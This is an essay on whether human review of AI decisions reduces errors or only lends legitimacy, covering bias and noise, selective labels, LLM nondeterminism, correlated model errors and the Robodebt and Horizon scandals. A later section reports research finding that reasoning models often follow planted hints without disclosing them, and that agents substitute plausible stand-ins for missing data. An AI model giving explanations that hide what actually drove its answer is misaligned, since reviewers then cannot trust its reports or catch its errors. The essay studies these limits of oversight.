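# Does Human Review of AI Decisions Add Error or Legitimacy?

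## Human review of AI decisions and the dispute about it

Human review of AI decisions is the practice of having a person check what an AI system produces, with the power to approve, change or reject it. In an invented but typical example, a woman applies to her town for help with living costs. An AI system compares her application with the town's records and proposes a refusal because her income appears to be over the limit. The town does not let the system refuse anyone by itself, so an official, the reviewer, opens the file, reads the proposal and has to sign before the letter can go out. If the official pays the woman anyway, that is an override, meaning a decision that departs from the AI system's output.

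*Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) examines Avola, a program that supports benefit caseworkers in the Netherlands. According to a public register of algorithms, the caseworkers have the final say. The study describes a hypothetical case in which an eligible person is still refused benefits because the personal data on file is out of date, the automatic check against official records goes wrong, and the caseworker trusts the program and misses the error. A member of an ombudsman's staff had raised outdated data as a possible problem.

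Defenders of human sign-off expect it to prevent mistakes like this one and to make someone answerable for the result. Critics doubt that it does either, and some think it adds mistakes of its own.

### Where the person stands

These arrangements are usually called "human in the loop", a phrase that covers too much. *Humanwashing* (2026) calls a typical definition, human input "at some level", practically meaningless. Part of the trouble is that several fields use the phrase in different senses. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, trace it to aviation, where the person in the loop must prevent harm, to autonomous weapons, where the person authorises the action, and to machine learning, where people supply the corrections from which a system learns.

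Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, sort the arrangements by what would happen if the person did nothing. The person is a gate if no decision would be made, and a switch if the system's decision would take effect anyway. A switch can redirect the process but is not necessary to it. The town's official is a gate, even when signing without reading. If refusal letters instead went out after two days unless an official stopped them, with nothing else changed, the official would be a switch, and a refusal nobody had looked at would stand.

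With that test in hand, four positions matter for the dispute:

- **Approving each case.** In case-by-case review, a person approves every single decision before it takes effect.
- **Monitoring and stepping in.** The system decides by default, and a person watches and intervenes when something looks wrong.
- **Hearing appeals.** A person looks only at decisions that somebody contests.
- **Auditing the whole.** A person goes through past decisions and error figures in search of patterns, and changes the system, not the single case.

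Appeals reach only those who complain. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, points out that a right to human intervention after the fact puts the burden on the person the decision has already harmed, who may lack the means or knowledge to use it. An audit comes too late for the woman in the example unless the town reopens her file, but it may spare many later applicants the same harm. Baum and Laux distinguish live control from an audit by whether the reviewer can act before the decision takes effect, regardless of the delay, so an official who goes through a week's refusals every Friday, before any letter leaves, still has live control.

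People can also set limits in advance, for instance by barring the system from proposing certain refusals. Baum and Laux use a self-driving car to show how one person can hold several roles at once. The driver must confirm a lane change, may overrule the car's choice of route, and cannot intervene in an emergency stop, but may be able to set the brakes' sensitivity beforehand.

A reviewer's position does not determine how independently they think. Baum and Laux contrast a judge, who weighs a computer's risk score alongside separate legal reasoning, with an intensive-care clinician who has worked with a warning system for so long that its models have changed the clinician's sense of which patients are in danger. The clinician can still overrule an alert, but the judgment they use to do so comes partly from the system, which is a problem if the hospital wants an independent check.

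### What counts as an error

An error is a departure from a standard, so anyone who counts errors has to choose a standard. Sometimes it is a known outcome, such as whether a laboratory finds cancer in a mole. It can also be a rule, such as the town's income limit, which gives a right answer once the true income is known. When neither is available, researchers often ask a panel of experts and treat its view as correct.

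Recorded outcomes, rules and expert judgments can all mislead. Recorded outcomes often stand in for what people care about. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023), which examines this problem in decision software, gives the example of courts' risk tools, which use re-arrest as a proxy for reoffending even though police do not arrest everyone who offends and sometimes arrest people who did not. A rule gives the wrong result when the facts on file are wrong. Experts also disagree. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of hiring software, warns against calling a system's agreement with one recruiter "human-level performance" unless the developers also report how much recruiters differ from one another.

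Yes-or-no decisions can be wrong in two ways, which are seldom equally harmful. A wrong refusal denies an applicant money she is legally entitled to, while a wrong approval spends public money on someone who does not qualify. *Debevoise & Plimpton Discusses the Myth of Artificial Intelligence Errors*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, gives the example of a dermatologist and a machine that are each right about 90% of moles but get different ones wrong. If the clinic does a biopsy whenever either one flags a mole as possible cancer, total errors go up because the clinic acts on the false alarms of both, but it misses fewer cancers. Patients are better off, since a needless biopsy is a small harm and a missed cancer can kill. Anyone asking whether a reviewer reduces errors therefore has to specify which errors, and what harm comes with reducing them.

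### Bias and noise

Errors also differ in their pattern, and most of the argument against human review rests on this difference. In *Noise and the Two Kinds of Error*, Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein explain it with teams of friends at a shooting arcade. One team is biased, with shots that land close together but well away from the bull's-eye. This consistency suggests that another shot would probably land in the same area, and that there may be a common cause, such as a bent sight on the rifle the friends share. When shots scatter all over the target, it is harder to predict the next one or explain the pattern. Kahneman and colleagues call this scatter noise.

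Bias in decisions is error that leans the same way across similar cases, as when a town refuses too many single parents. Noise is unwanted variation, when similar cases get different answers for no good reason. If one official would approve a file that a colleague would refuse, the outcome depends on which of them the applicant happens to get. In Behavioral Scientist's *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About 'Noise'*, Kahneman recalls finding noise among insurance underwriters who judged exactly the same thing. He was struck by how much there was and how little people knew about it.

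For decisions that come out as a number, a formula ties the two together:

mean squared error = bias² + noise²

Mean squared error is the average of the squared differences between each answer and the right one. Bias is the average error, counting overpayments as positive and underpayments as negative. Noise is the standard deviation of the errors, which measures how widely they spread around their average.

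Suppose the right payment for a certain kind of claimant is 100. A machine always sets it at 110. Every error is +10, so the bias is 10, the noise is zero and the mean squared error is 10² = 100. Officials set the payment at 90, 100 or 110 equally often. Their errors of −10, 0 and +10 average to zero, so they have no bias, and their mean squared error is (100 + 0 + 100)/3 ≈ 66.7.

| | Payments | Bias | Noise | Mean squared error | After the best single correction |
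|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | always 110 | 10 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Officials | 90, 100 or 110 equally often | 0 | about 8.2 | 66.7 | 66.7 |

Critics of review care about the last column. Somebody who notices that the machine always overpays by 10 can subtract 10 from every payment and remove the whole error. Any fixed adjustment would make the officials less accurate, because they are already right on average. If they all subtracted 10, they would pay 80, 90 or 100, with a mean squared error of 166.7. The town could cut the officials' error to about 22 by having three of them judge each claim independently and paying the average, but this would triple the number of judgments.

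But the officials start with the smaller error, and the machine does better than them only when someone finds and fixes the fault. The formula also treats an overpayment of 10 and an underpayment of 10 as equally bad, though the claimant may well consider the underpayment worse.

### Decisions with no right answer, and outcomes nobody sees

Some decisions have no agreed right answer. The Debevoise & Plimpton article gives the examples of choosing who deserves a job interview and ranking patients who are waiting for a kidney. A patient who scores 9.542 ranks ahead of one who scores 9.541, but the article treats the two as equal for practical purposes and argues that some other method should decide between them. A reviewer who swaps them neither adds nor removes an error. The swap can still be criticized if the reviewer had no good reason for it or if the next reviewer would not have done the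 same.

Another difficulty arises when a right answer exists, or would have existed, but the decision hides it. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) explains it with bail. If a judge releases a defendant, the court later learns whether that person came to trial or committed another crime, but if the judge keeps the defendant in jail, nobody can learn what would have happened after release. Banks have the same gap in their records, because a loan they refused can neither default nor be repaid.

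*Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) distinguishes two forms of the gap. The fact may exist for everybody but stay hidden for the people the decision turned away, or it may never come into being. The woman's benefit claim is an example of the first, since she has a true income that an auditor with enough time could find out. A refused loan is an example of the second, because the applicant never has the chance to repay it or default.

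Software trained on such records has the same gap. Suppose Y is the outcome, X is what the file contains about a person, and D = 1 means that an earlier human decision allowed the outcome to be observed. A bank wants to know P(Y | X), the chance that any applicant with this file will repay. As *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) explains, its records support only P(Y | X, D = 1), the chance for applicants whom a banker had already approved. The two can differ considerably if the banker was good at judging who would repay. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) adds that a judge may have seen information that is not in the file. In that case, the people released differ from the people detained in ways that the data does not show, and comparisons of algorithms with judges may yield only a range of possible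 answers unless the researcher assumes that these hidden differences do not exist.

When records show only wrong approvals, a reviewer can look better simply by refusing more loans. For example, a bank's AI system might approve 60 loans, of which 6 would default. A reviewer might then turn down 20 of them, 4 that would have defaulted and 16 that would have been repaid. The bank's records would show 40 loans and 2 defaults, so the default rate would fall from 10% to 5%, but the records would not show the 16 wrong refusals.

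### Two claims for review and an argument against it

People who require human review usually make two claims for it, one of which is that it reduces wrong decisions. Green, who read 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms, describes the hope behind them as a compromise in which governments get the accuracy and consistency of software while a person guards against its errors and considers individual circumstances. Agencies have publicly defended their software this way. Officials in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, whose software scores reports of child neglect, wrote that the tool had "few, if any, unintended adverse effects" because workers were willing to use their own discretion.

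The other claim concerns accountability and legitimacy, and would matter even if the number of errors stayed the same. Accountability means that someone must explain a decision to others, who can judge it and impose consequences. On this view, the official who signs a refusal can be called to explain it, whereas software cannot be held to account. Legitimacy can be normative, meaning that the people subject to a decision have good reason to accept the authority behind it, or perceived, meaning that they regard the decision and its maker as fair and rightful. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) describes the reasoning now common among US policymakers as intuitive and reassuring: the system assists, a person reviews, and accountability stays where it was.

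Against these claims stands an argument whose parts critics often make separately. Put together, it runs:

1. Machine errors are systematic and traceable: they lean the same way across similar cases, and people can find the cause in the records and correct it at its source.
2. Human errors are unpredictable, above all under time pressure.
3. So the reviewer adds more error than the review removes.
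4. Accountability needs control over the decision, and the reviewer lacks it.
5. So review gives only the appearance of accountability.

Premises 1 and 2 are factual claims that experts dispute. Eric Brandwine, a senior engineer at Amazon Security, argued in June 2026 that human approval fails quickly because people stop paying attention. The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing because humans stop paying attention* reports his argument, which cites alarm fatigue and the strain of repeated decisions. But fading attention is a fairly predictable fault, as is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output and neglect evidence against it. Schneier on Security's *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes* argues the opposite of both premises. Experience makes it fairly easy to guess where people will make mistakes, according to the essay, while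 AI mistakes are distinctively strange.

Premise 3 does not follow from premises 1 and 2 alone, as the payments example shows. If an official ignored the machine's figure of 110 and paid an amount they chose themselves, the mean squared error would fall from 100 to 66.7. But if someone had already corrected the machine, the same official would raise the error from 0 to 66.7. To establish premise 3, a critic also has to show how large the two errors are, and that organisations actually make the corrections that traceability allows.

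Critics also argue that checking AI output may be harder than it looks. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), which draws on policing, accepts that a person can sensibly review a narrow tool that gives a score, because the reviewer only has to ask whether the score makes sense in a familiar context. But when a general-purpose system writes the whole analysis, the reviewer has to already know the right analysis, or work it out again, to find a mistake. In medicine, *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities* (2026) reports that on complex reasoning tasks, AI systems alone can outperform people who have access to those same systems.

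Premises 4 and 5 do not depend on the error count. Someone could accept that reviewers catch many mistakes and still hold that the wrong person answers for the rest. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon, 2026) describes an endocrinologist who judges a thyroid nodule to be a harmless cyst while an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious. Following the tool may mean needless treatment. Overruling it means extra paperwork, a worried patient and having to justify skipping the biopsy, and it puts the patient at risk if the tool was right. A defender of review would say the doctor has enough control because she is formally free to choose, while a critic would say the tool's makers have shifted their responsibility onto her.

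Much of the dispute depends on how far the reviewer's lack of control can be repaired. Nominal review exists on paper but lacks the time, information, competence or authority to change outcomes. Spatola calls such oversight "procedural theater", and a Lancet viewpoint summarised in HIFA's *Who's really in the loop* (2026) refers to "symbolic reassurance". Neither phrase settles whether review would still be symbolic if an official had an hour for each file and the authority to pay. According to In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI*, a person with a purely symbolic role can still make an AI system's decision feel more familiar, so an office that wanted only perceived legitimacy could get some of it from nominal review.

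The evidence on the five premises comes next, in the order of their numbers, beginning with the errors of machines.

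## Are machine errors systematic and traceable?

How far premise 1 holds depends on the kind of machine and on what "traceable" means.

Suppose the town finds that its system wrongly refused a seasonal worker. The error is repeatable if running the same file again produces the same refusal. It is predictable if someone could have foreseen that the system would make mistakes on seasonal workers. It is explainable if someone can say why the system refused the worker, for instance because the program multiplied one good month's wages by twelve. It is attributable if someone can identify who was at fault, perhaps the programmer or the manager who bought the program without testing it. An error can have some of these properties and lack others. For example, a system may repeat a mistake for years before anyone can explain it, and people who can explain a mistake may still not agree on who was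 at fault.

Offices use three main kinds of system. A program with fixed rules carries out instructions that somebody wrote, such as an income limit. A trained scoring model estimates a probability, such as the chance that a claim contains a mistake, from patterns in past cases. A large language model produces text from patterns in an enormous body of writing, and an office can put it to almost any task by typing an instruction. Roughly, they compare like this:

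| | Fixed rules | Trained scoring model | Large language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeatable | Yes, given the same data and conditions | Yes, if the office keeps the same version | Often not, unless the operator sets it up for that |
| Predictable | Largely, by reading and testing the rules | For groups of cases, not for one person | In part: some failures recur, others vary from run to run |
| Explainable | Yes | In part: which facts moved the score | Poorly, because its stated reasons may not be the real ones |
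| Attributable | Usually, to whoever wrote or approved the rule | Harder: data, design and cut-off may all contribute | Hardest: model maker, software supplier and office all shape the output |

*Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* points out that when a system uses fixed rules, anyone able to read the code can check an output by following the program's logic. A scoring model instead uses numerical weights, possibly millions of them, that do not correspond to rules a person could read. Developers can still change one input at a time and see how the score changes. This shows which facts affected the score, but not whether they should have.

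A score also makes individual errors hard to identify. If a bank's model gives 100 applicants a 30% risk of default and the model is accurate, about 30 of them will default. A bank that refuses all 100 turns away about 70 people who would have repaid, and nobody can tell beforehand which 70.

### What an auditor can do with a machine

The best case for the premise is that an auditor can test a machine in ways that don't work on an official. The town can run last year's 10,000 files through its program again over a weekend. The auditor can change one fact in a file, such as a seasonal job to a permanent one, and see whether the refusal disappears. An official who got the same file twice would probably remember it. Large numbers of errors are also easy to count by group, and developers of scoring models routinely compare error rates by ethnicity, sex or age. Once someone finds a fault, one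 correction covers every future claim, and the town can rerun the old files to correct past ones. Until then, though, the fault is more harmful because it affects everyone it applies to.

Some of this carries over to language models. *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios* (2025) examined records of 900 runs in which models acted as agents, carrying out tasks step by step with software tools. Four kinds of failure recurred across models from different families. Two of these were guessing how a database was organised without checking, and replacing something missing with a plausible substitute. An office that expects a model to guess can require it to inspect the database before taking any other step.

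Exact re-runs are harder. Operators can set a model's "temperature", which controls how much chance affects its word choice, to zero so that it always picks the most probable next word. The same question should then give the same answer. In Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, researchers sent one model the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at that setting and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens (words or pieces of words). They first diverged at the 103rd, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

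The answers varied because servers process each request in a batch with other people's, and the size of the batch depends on how busy the server is. Batch size changes the order in which the computer adds numbers. Because the computer rounds as it goes, a different order can give a slightly different total, which occasionally leads the model to choose a different word. When the researchers fixed the order, all 1,000 answers were identical, but a speed test took 42 seconds, compared with 26 for the standard software. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) later reported a lower average slowdown of about 34%. Repeatability is therefore available, and an office deciding on benefits might well accept the slower speed. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found the problem worst in reasoning models,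 which write out long chains of working before they answer, since a tiny rounding difference early on can change the rest of the chain.

An auditor can look for faults even if the model doesn't give the same answer every time. Running the seasonal worker's file 100 times and counting the refusals shows whether the refusal was a fluke or close to certain. This helps the worker less, because she wants to know what happened to her claim in March. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) notes that companies may update a model without announcing it or changing its name, and in that case nobody can re-run March's decision in June. The town can save the input, the output and whatever version details the company supplies, but those records aren't enough to test why the claim was refused.

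### Do language models err at random?

In a January 2025 essay on Schneier on Security, Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders doubt that language models' errors follow much of a pattern. A person who gets one calculus problem wrong will probably get others wrong too, and will often admit to not knowing calculus. Language models' mistakes, they argue, are spread fairly evenly across topics and are presented as confidently as correct answers. If so, a reviewer could not use topic or confidence to decide which outputs to check. Schneier and Sanders give examples rather than measurements, and they concede that people share some of these quirks, since small changes in wording also sway answers to opinion polls.

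Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, did measure it. They put each question to a model at least 30 times and split its error into bias and variance, much as in the payments formula, where variance corresponds to noise². Their main figure, error-incoherence, is the share of the error that comes from variance:

error-incoherence = variance / (bias² + variance)

Error-incoherence is the share of a model's error that comes from variance rather than bias. It is 0 when the model gives the same wrong answer every time and 1 when its answers vary but are right on average. One version of the calculation scores each option as 1 if the model picks it and 0 if not, then adds up the squared differences from the scores for the correct answer. If a model picks the right option 60% of the time and one particular wrong option the other 40%, its bias² is 0.4² + 0.4² = 0.32, its variance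 is 0.48, and its error-incoherence is 0.48/0.80 = 0.6. A model that picked the wrong option every time would have an error-incoherence of 0, although it would be wrong far more often.

The tests covered Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the openly available Qwen3 models, on science and general knowledge questions, software repairs and questions about the models' attitudes to safety. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the larger the share of their error that came from inconsistency. The same was true when the researchers compared a model's longer and shorter attempts at a single question. Bigger Qwen3 models erred more consistently than small ones on easy questions but less consistently on the hardest, though the researchers call the trend on the hardest questions noisy.

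Hägele and colleagues collected 320 answers per question from o4-mini and averaged them in groups of up to 32. Variance fell in inverse proportion to group size, as the formula predicts, and bias did not change. An office can therefore reduce random error by asking the same question repeatedly, as Schneier and Sanders also recommend, but this will not correct a mistake the model makes every time.

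In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, the blogger RobertM objects that the paper's measure of incoherence is only a ratio, so a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 counts as extremely incoherent although it is hardly ever wrong. RobertM also argues that larger models were no less consistent than small ones in most of the experiments, and that the paper draws unjustified conclusions about the goals of future AI. A reply from the paper's side agreed with some of these points and proposed calling the quantity something like "cross-sample error-consistency". The dispute over future goals has little bearing on the premise that errors are traceable, which depends only on whether a model's mistakes repeat.

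*another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that the scatter in the results on reasoning length may come from the questions rather than the models, because some questions may allow more wrong answers that a long chain of reasoning can make plausible. Even if this is right, an office that gives long, difficult cases to a language model would still see errors that vary from run to run.

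Newer models are still inconsistent. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, running each model five times per task on a set of customer service cases and a set of general assistant tasks. They scored consistency as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and one that succeeds in four runs out of five scores 0.36. Consistency was low for all the models, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rephrasing an instruction without changing its meaning also disrupted many of the models, though the latest did somewhat better.

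Consistency doesn't guarantee a correct answer either. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026), which analyses 8,000 agent runs by four models, looked at 61 hard cases in which a model behaved the same way each time. An automatic check marked 52 of them wrong, but about 30% of those were right answers in different words, which leaves roughly 36 consistent mistakes.

The evidence on warning signs is better than Schneier and Sanders feared but far from reassuring. Rabanser and colleagues found that recent models' stated confidence matches their success rate more closely than earlier models' did. But a model that reports 80% confidence in every answer and is right 80% of the time matches perfectly, and its confidence still doesn't help a reviewer decide which answers to check. Recent models got better at distinguishing their failures from their successes on the customer service cases but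 not on the assistant tasks, where some got worse. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, found a similar weakness in GPT-5-mini, whose confidence was distributed in much the same way for right and wrong answers.

### Different models, same mistakes

Language models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used two large collections of multiple-choice results to measure how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. In the first, 71 models answered 14,042 questions with four options each. They agreed 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had picked wrong answers at random. In the second, which had 349 models and usually ten options, the rate was 42%, compared with about 13% by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often, as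 one would expect. More surprisingly, so did more accurate models, even when different companies had built them.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law* (2026) reports an even stronger effect. Models that got a legal question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although 98.4% of the questions were answered correctly by at least one model.

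Some of this agreement probably reflects the questions, since some wrong options are tempting to everyone. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) tested 46 openly available models and human volunteers on everyday reasoning problems, and found that the models made similar errors to one another, which broadly resembled the humans' errors. This weakens the claim that AI mistakes are fundamentally unlike human ones, at least for this sort of problem.

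The findings on shared errors and on scatter can be reconciled. Kim and colleagues compared models mostly on multiple-choice questions, where a common misconception can lead different models to the same wrong answer. Hägele and colleagues saw scatter grow as the reasoning and the sequence of actions got longer, which gives two runs more chances to diverge. A language model that checks whether a form is complete may therefore behave somewhat like the machine that always paid 110. One that spends an hour investigating a claim may make a different mistake each time, and premise 1 is much weaker for that kind of task.

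Shared errors also undermine a popular way to find errors, having a second model grade the first. When Kim and colleagues used one model to judge others, it overrated models less accurate than itself because it marked their wrong answers correct when it would have given the same ones. An auditor who counts errors this way misses the mistakes both models share, so the count is too low.

### The reasons a model gives

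A language model can at least give an explanation on request, which no scoring model does. Reasoning models also write out their working before they answer, and it would help if an official could read it to find where the error came in.

Researchers have tested whether a model's written reasoning reflects what produced its answer by planting a hint in the question, such as a remark pointing to one of the options. In these tests, models frequently follow the hint without mentioning it in their reasoning, according to *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026). They may also keep writing out their reasoning long after they have settled on an answer. Written reasoning tends to be more faithful when the model needs it to solve the problem. In a comparison described in *Lie to Me* (2026), three reasoning models were substantially more faithful than ordinary ones, but the researchers had tried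 only one kind of hint on one set of questions.

Suppose the town's language model refuses a claim and writes in its letter that the applicant's income is over the limit. The refusal might actually have depended on a neighbour's remark that happened to be in the file. The letter would still sound sensible, so a reviewer who read only the letter would have no reason to suspect the remark. An auditor could check by running the file many times with and without the remark and comparing how often the model refuses. The error can therefore be traced even though the explanation is unreliable, but tracing it takes an experiment that an official with many letters to sign is unlikely to run.

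### Robodebt and Horizon

The ability to trace an error helps only if somebody traces it. Two well-known scandals involved ordinary software, whose errors should be more systematic and traceable than those of modern AI.

The first is Australia's "Robodebt", which ran from 2015 to 2019 and sent welfare recipients demands to repay benefits. The Independent's *Australia agrees record payout for victims of illegal Robodebt scheme* reports that the system averaged income figures from the tax office over fortnights, which produced false debts for people with irregular work. For example, a woman might earn A$2,000 a fortnight for half a year, lose her job, and claim benefits for the other half, truthfully reporting no income. Averaging her annual total of A$26,000 over 26 fortnights gives A$1,000 for each, so she would appear to have earned money while on benefits and to owe those benefits back.

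Anyone who could do the division could explain this mistake, which recurred in every similar file and affected more than 440,000 people. Officials were the first to see the problem. Government lawyers advised in 2014, before the scheme began, that this kind of averaging would need a change in the law, and a royal commission later found that officials went ahead despite knowing that the scheme was unlawful. Recipients were publicising their false debts by early 2017, but the government stopped relying on averaging only in late 2019, when the case reached the Federal Court. According to TRT World's *Australia to pay $310 million to victims*, the scheme had recovered the money with little or no human oversight. Settlements in 2020 and 2025 brought total redress to about A$2.4 billion.

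Assigning blame for Robodebt took longer than explaining its arithmetic. Australia's National Anti-Corruption Commission heard 39 witnesses in private for its reinvestigation and produced a 445-page report. Independent Australia's *NACC's non-public 'Robodebt Six' hearings failed us all* complains that the reinvestigation all but exonerated the most senior figures.

Errors were harder to reproduce and trace in Horizon, the accounting system that Fujitsu supplied and the British Post Office began installing in its branches in 1999. Horizon sometimes showed shortfalls that did not exist. The Callendar Square bug, for example, could leave terminals in the same branch with different records of a transfer, so the accounts failed to balance. Such faults appeared only under particular conditions, so running the branch's figures again the next day could show nothing wrong. Fujitsu staff could also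 alter branch records remotely, which the Post Office long denied, so a log entry did not prove who had made it. Even a program that follows fixed rules can produce errors that are hard to reproduce or attribute once it is large enough.

The people who ran the branches, called sub-postmasters, had to repay the missing money. Courts convicted more than 900 people in cases that relied on Horizon's figures, and thousands more paid shortfalls out of their own pockets or lost their businesses. By 2000, sub-postmasters were reporting unexplained shortfalls, among them Alan Bates, who later led the campaign against the Post Office. Many recall the helpline telling them that nobody else had the problem. Fujitsu's staff had also known of faults from early on. The magazine Computer Weekly published seven of the sub-postmasters' stories in 2009. In December 2019, twenty years after the first installations,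 the High Court ruled that Horizon had contained bugs capable of causing the shortfalls. Parliament quashed most of the remaining convictions in May 2024.

In both cases, the people harmed could each see only their own account, and a single wrong balance looks like a personal mistake. The organisations that could have compared thousands of accounts were the ones claiming the money. English courts also presumed that a computer had been working properly unless there was evidence to the contrary, and Fujitsu held the detailed logs that might have provided that evidence. Critics of human review who argue that machine errors can be corrected should also account for the years in which nobody corrected these.

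### Two agencies that are wrong equally often

Suppose two benefit agencies each decide 10,000 claims a year, from the same 10,000 people, and get 5% wrong, always by refusing someone who qualifies. Agency A wrongly refuses the same 500 seasonal workers every year, while Agency B's 500 wrong refusals fall on its claimants at random.

After ten years, each agency has made 5,000 wrong refusals. At A, the same 500 people have each been wrongly refused ten times. At B, about 40% of claimants have been wrongly refused at least once (1 − 0.95¹⁰), and only about one in 16,000 has been wrongly refused five or more times. If a household can borrow to get through one bad year but not ten, A does far more harm with the same error rate. A also shuts one group out of the benefit entirely. B is unfair in a different way, since two identical claims can get different answers, but nobody at B can expect to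 be wrongly refused every time.

B's claimants can also protect themselves by applying again. After a wrong refusal, they have a 5% chance of another, provided the new decision is independent of the old one. If B made three independent decisions on each claim and followed the majority, the error rate would fall from 5% to about 0.7%, or from 500 people a year to about 73. At A, applying again or taking the majority of three decisions would lead to the same refusal. Moving to another agency might not help either if its system had the same blind spot. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 employers who each picked a language model at random to rank the same CVs and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with an expected 0.3% if the employers had ranked people at random.

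Errors are easier to correct at A. One change to the treatment of seasonal workers removes all 500 errors, and the old files show whom the agency owes money. B has no comparable fix. It can pay for extra decisions every year, and to find its past victims it would have to decide every old claim again.

All of this assumes that somebody discovers the fault at A. An auditor who checked 200 random files from either agency against the claimants' real circumstances would expect to find about ten wrong refusals, and at A all of them would involve seasonal workers. But if the fault lay in A's rule for calculating income, an auditor who used the same rule would find no errors there.

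## Are human errors unpredictable?

Premise 2 covers both officials who decide claims alone and officials who review a machine's proposal, two groups that researchers mostly study separately. Reviewers may make a different kind of mistake because they start from a proposed answer instead of the file. Most evidence on people working alone comes from insurance companies and courts, while most evidence on reviewers comes from medicine.

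### People judging alone

A noise audit gives several people the same case and measures how much their answers differ. Kahneman's 2015 audit of insurance underwriters covered 48 people who set premiums at one large company, according to Insurance Thought Leadership's *Our Big Problem Noise*. For each pair of underwriters, the audit divided the difference between their premiums by the average of the two. Premiums of $7,250 and $12,750, which average $10,000, would therefore differ by 55%. That was the median difference among the underwriters, strategy+business' *How noisy is your company?* (2021) reports. Claims adjusters, who decide how much to pay out, differed by 43%. When Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein asked 828 senior executives how much expert judgments would vary, the median answer was 10%.

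An audit like this is easy to run because it doesn't require knowing the right answer. But it can't show which of two premiums was closer to correct, only that they can't both have been right. Kahneman still concluded, in Conversable Economist's *Bias Has Been Overestimated at the Expense of Noise* (2019), that the underwriters were wasting their time as far as assessing risk was concerned.

Judges also give different sentences for the same case. Clancy, Bartolomeo and colleagues (1981), in *Sentence Decisionmaking*, surveyed federal judges across the United States. An essay by Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, quoted in Simple Justice's *The Sound of Uniqueness* (2021), describes 208 judges considering the same 16 cases. The average sentence was seven years, and two judges picked at random differed by about three and a half years on average, according to Next Big Idea Club's *Noise*. The judges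 considered these cases on paper and never saw the defendants. Real cases are harder to compare because no two are identical, but TRAC's *Equal Justice and Sentencing Practices Among Federal District Court Judges*, which examines actual sentences, also treats the judge's identity as an influence on outcomes, alongside the law and the facts.

Discussion doesn't necessarily reduce disagreement among experts. *Improving the use of expert opinion in disease risk analysis* (2026) includes an audit of seven experts who estimated the risks that various infections posed to the sihek, a bird that conservationists are returning to the wild. The experts gave their estimates in two rounds, under a procedure that includes discussion. From the first round to the second, disagreement grew on nine of the 20 quantities, shrank on seven and stayed the same on four.

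### Which differences are predictable

Scatter among people isn't the same as unpredictability in any one of them. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein divide noise by where it comes from. Level noise is the difference between people's averages, as when one judge is harsher than another across the board. Pattern noise is the difference in how people respond to particular kinds of case. Occasion noise is the difference between one person's answers to the same case at different times. *Precision in the Face of Noise*, which applies the scheme to radiotherapy, gives the formula and counts occasion noise as part of pattern noise:

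system noise² = level noise² + pattern noise²

Suppose a court's sentences have 3 months of level noise and 4 months of pattern noise. The total noise is 5 months, because the squares add (9 + 16 = 25). Training every judge to be equally severe on average would remove all the level noise but reduce the total only to 4 months.

Pattern noise is usually the largest source of noise, according to the essay in Simple Justice. If one judge gives robbers six years and fraudsters two, and another does the reverse, both average four years. There is no level noise, but a fraudster's sentence is three times as long under the second judge. The fraudster cannot foresee this before the court assigns a judge, but a local lawyer who knows both judges easily could, and so could a court that kept figures by judge and type of crime.

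Premise 2 depends on occasion noise, because knowing the person doesn't help to predict it. Occasion noise is real, though researchers have measured it less often, partly because people remember cases they have seen before. *Noise* (Kahneman, Rosenfield and colleagues, 2016) reports that when software developers estimated on two separate days how long the same task would take, their estimates differed by 71% on average. Fingerprint examiners have also changed their opinions when they saw the same prints again weeks later.

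A person's leanings can be predictable even when nobody can explain them. A 1974 report on sentencing from the Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the US federal courts, found that judges disagreed about some of the issues in its test cases, but these disagreements had no noticeable effect on how much their sentences differed. In that respect a judge resembles a scoring model, whose leanings an auditor can measure from its decisions even when nobody can identify them by examining its internal workings.

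Organisations can also use rules to reduce scatter in human judgments. Congress passed a law in 1984 that led to mandatory sentencing ranges, and differences between judges fell significantly. In 2005 the Supreme Court made the ranges advisory and the differences doubled, according to strategy+business. The blog Simple Justice still calls the guidelines horrible because, it argues, they were based on politics rather than evidence. Judges who sentence uniformly can still be wrong, like the machine that always paid 110.

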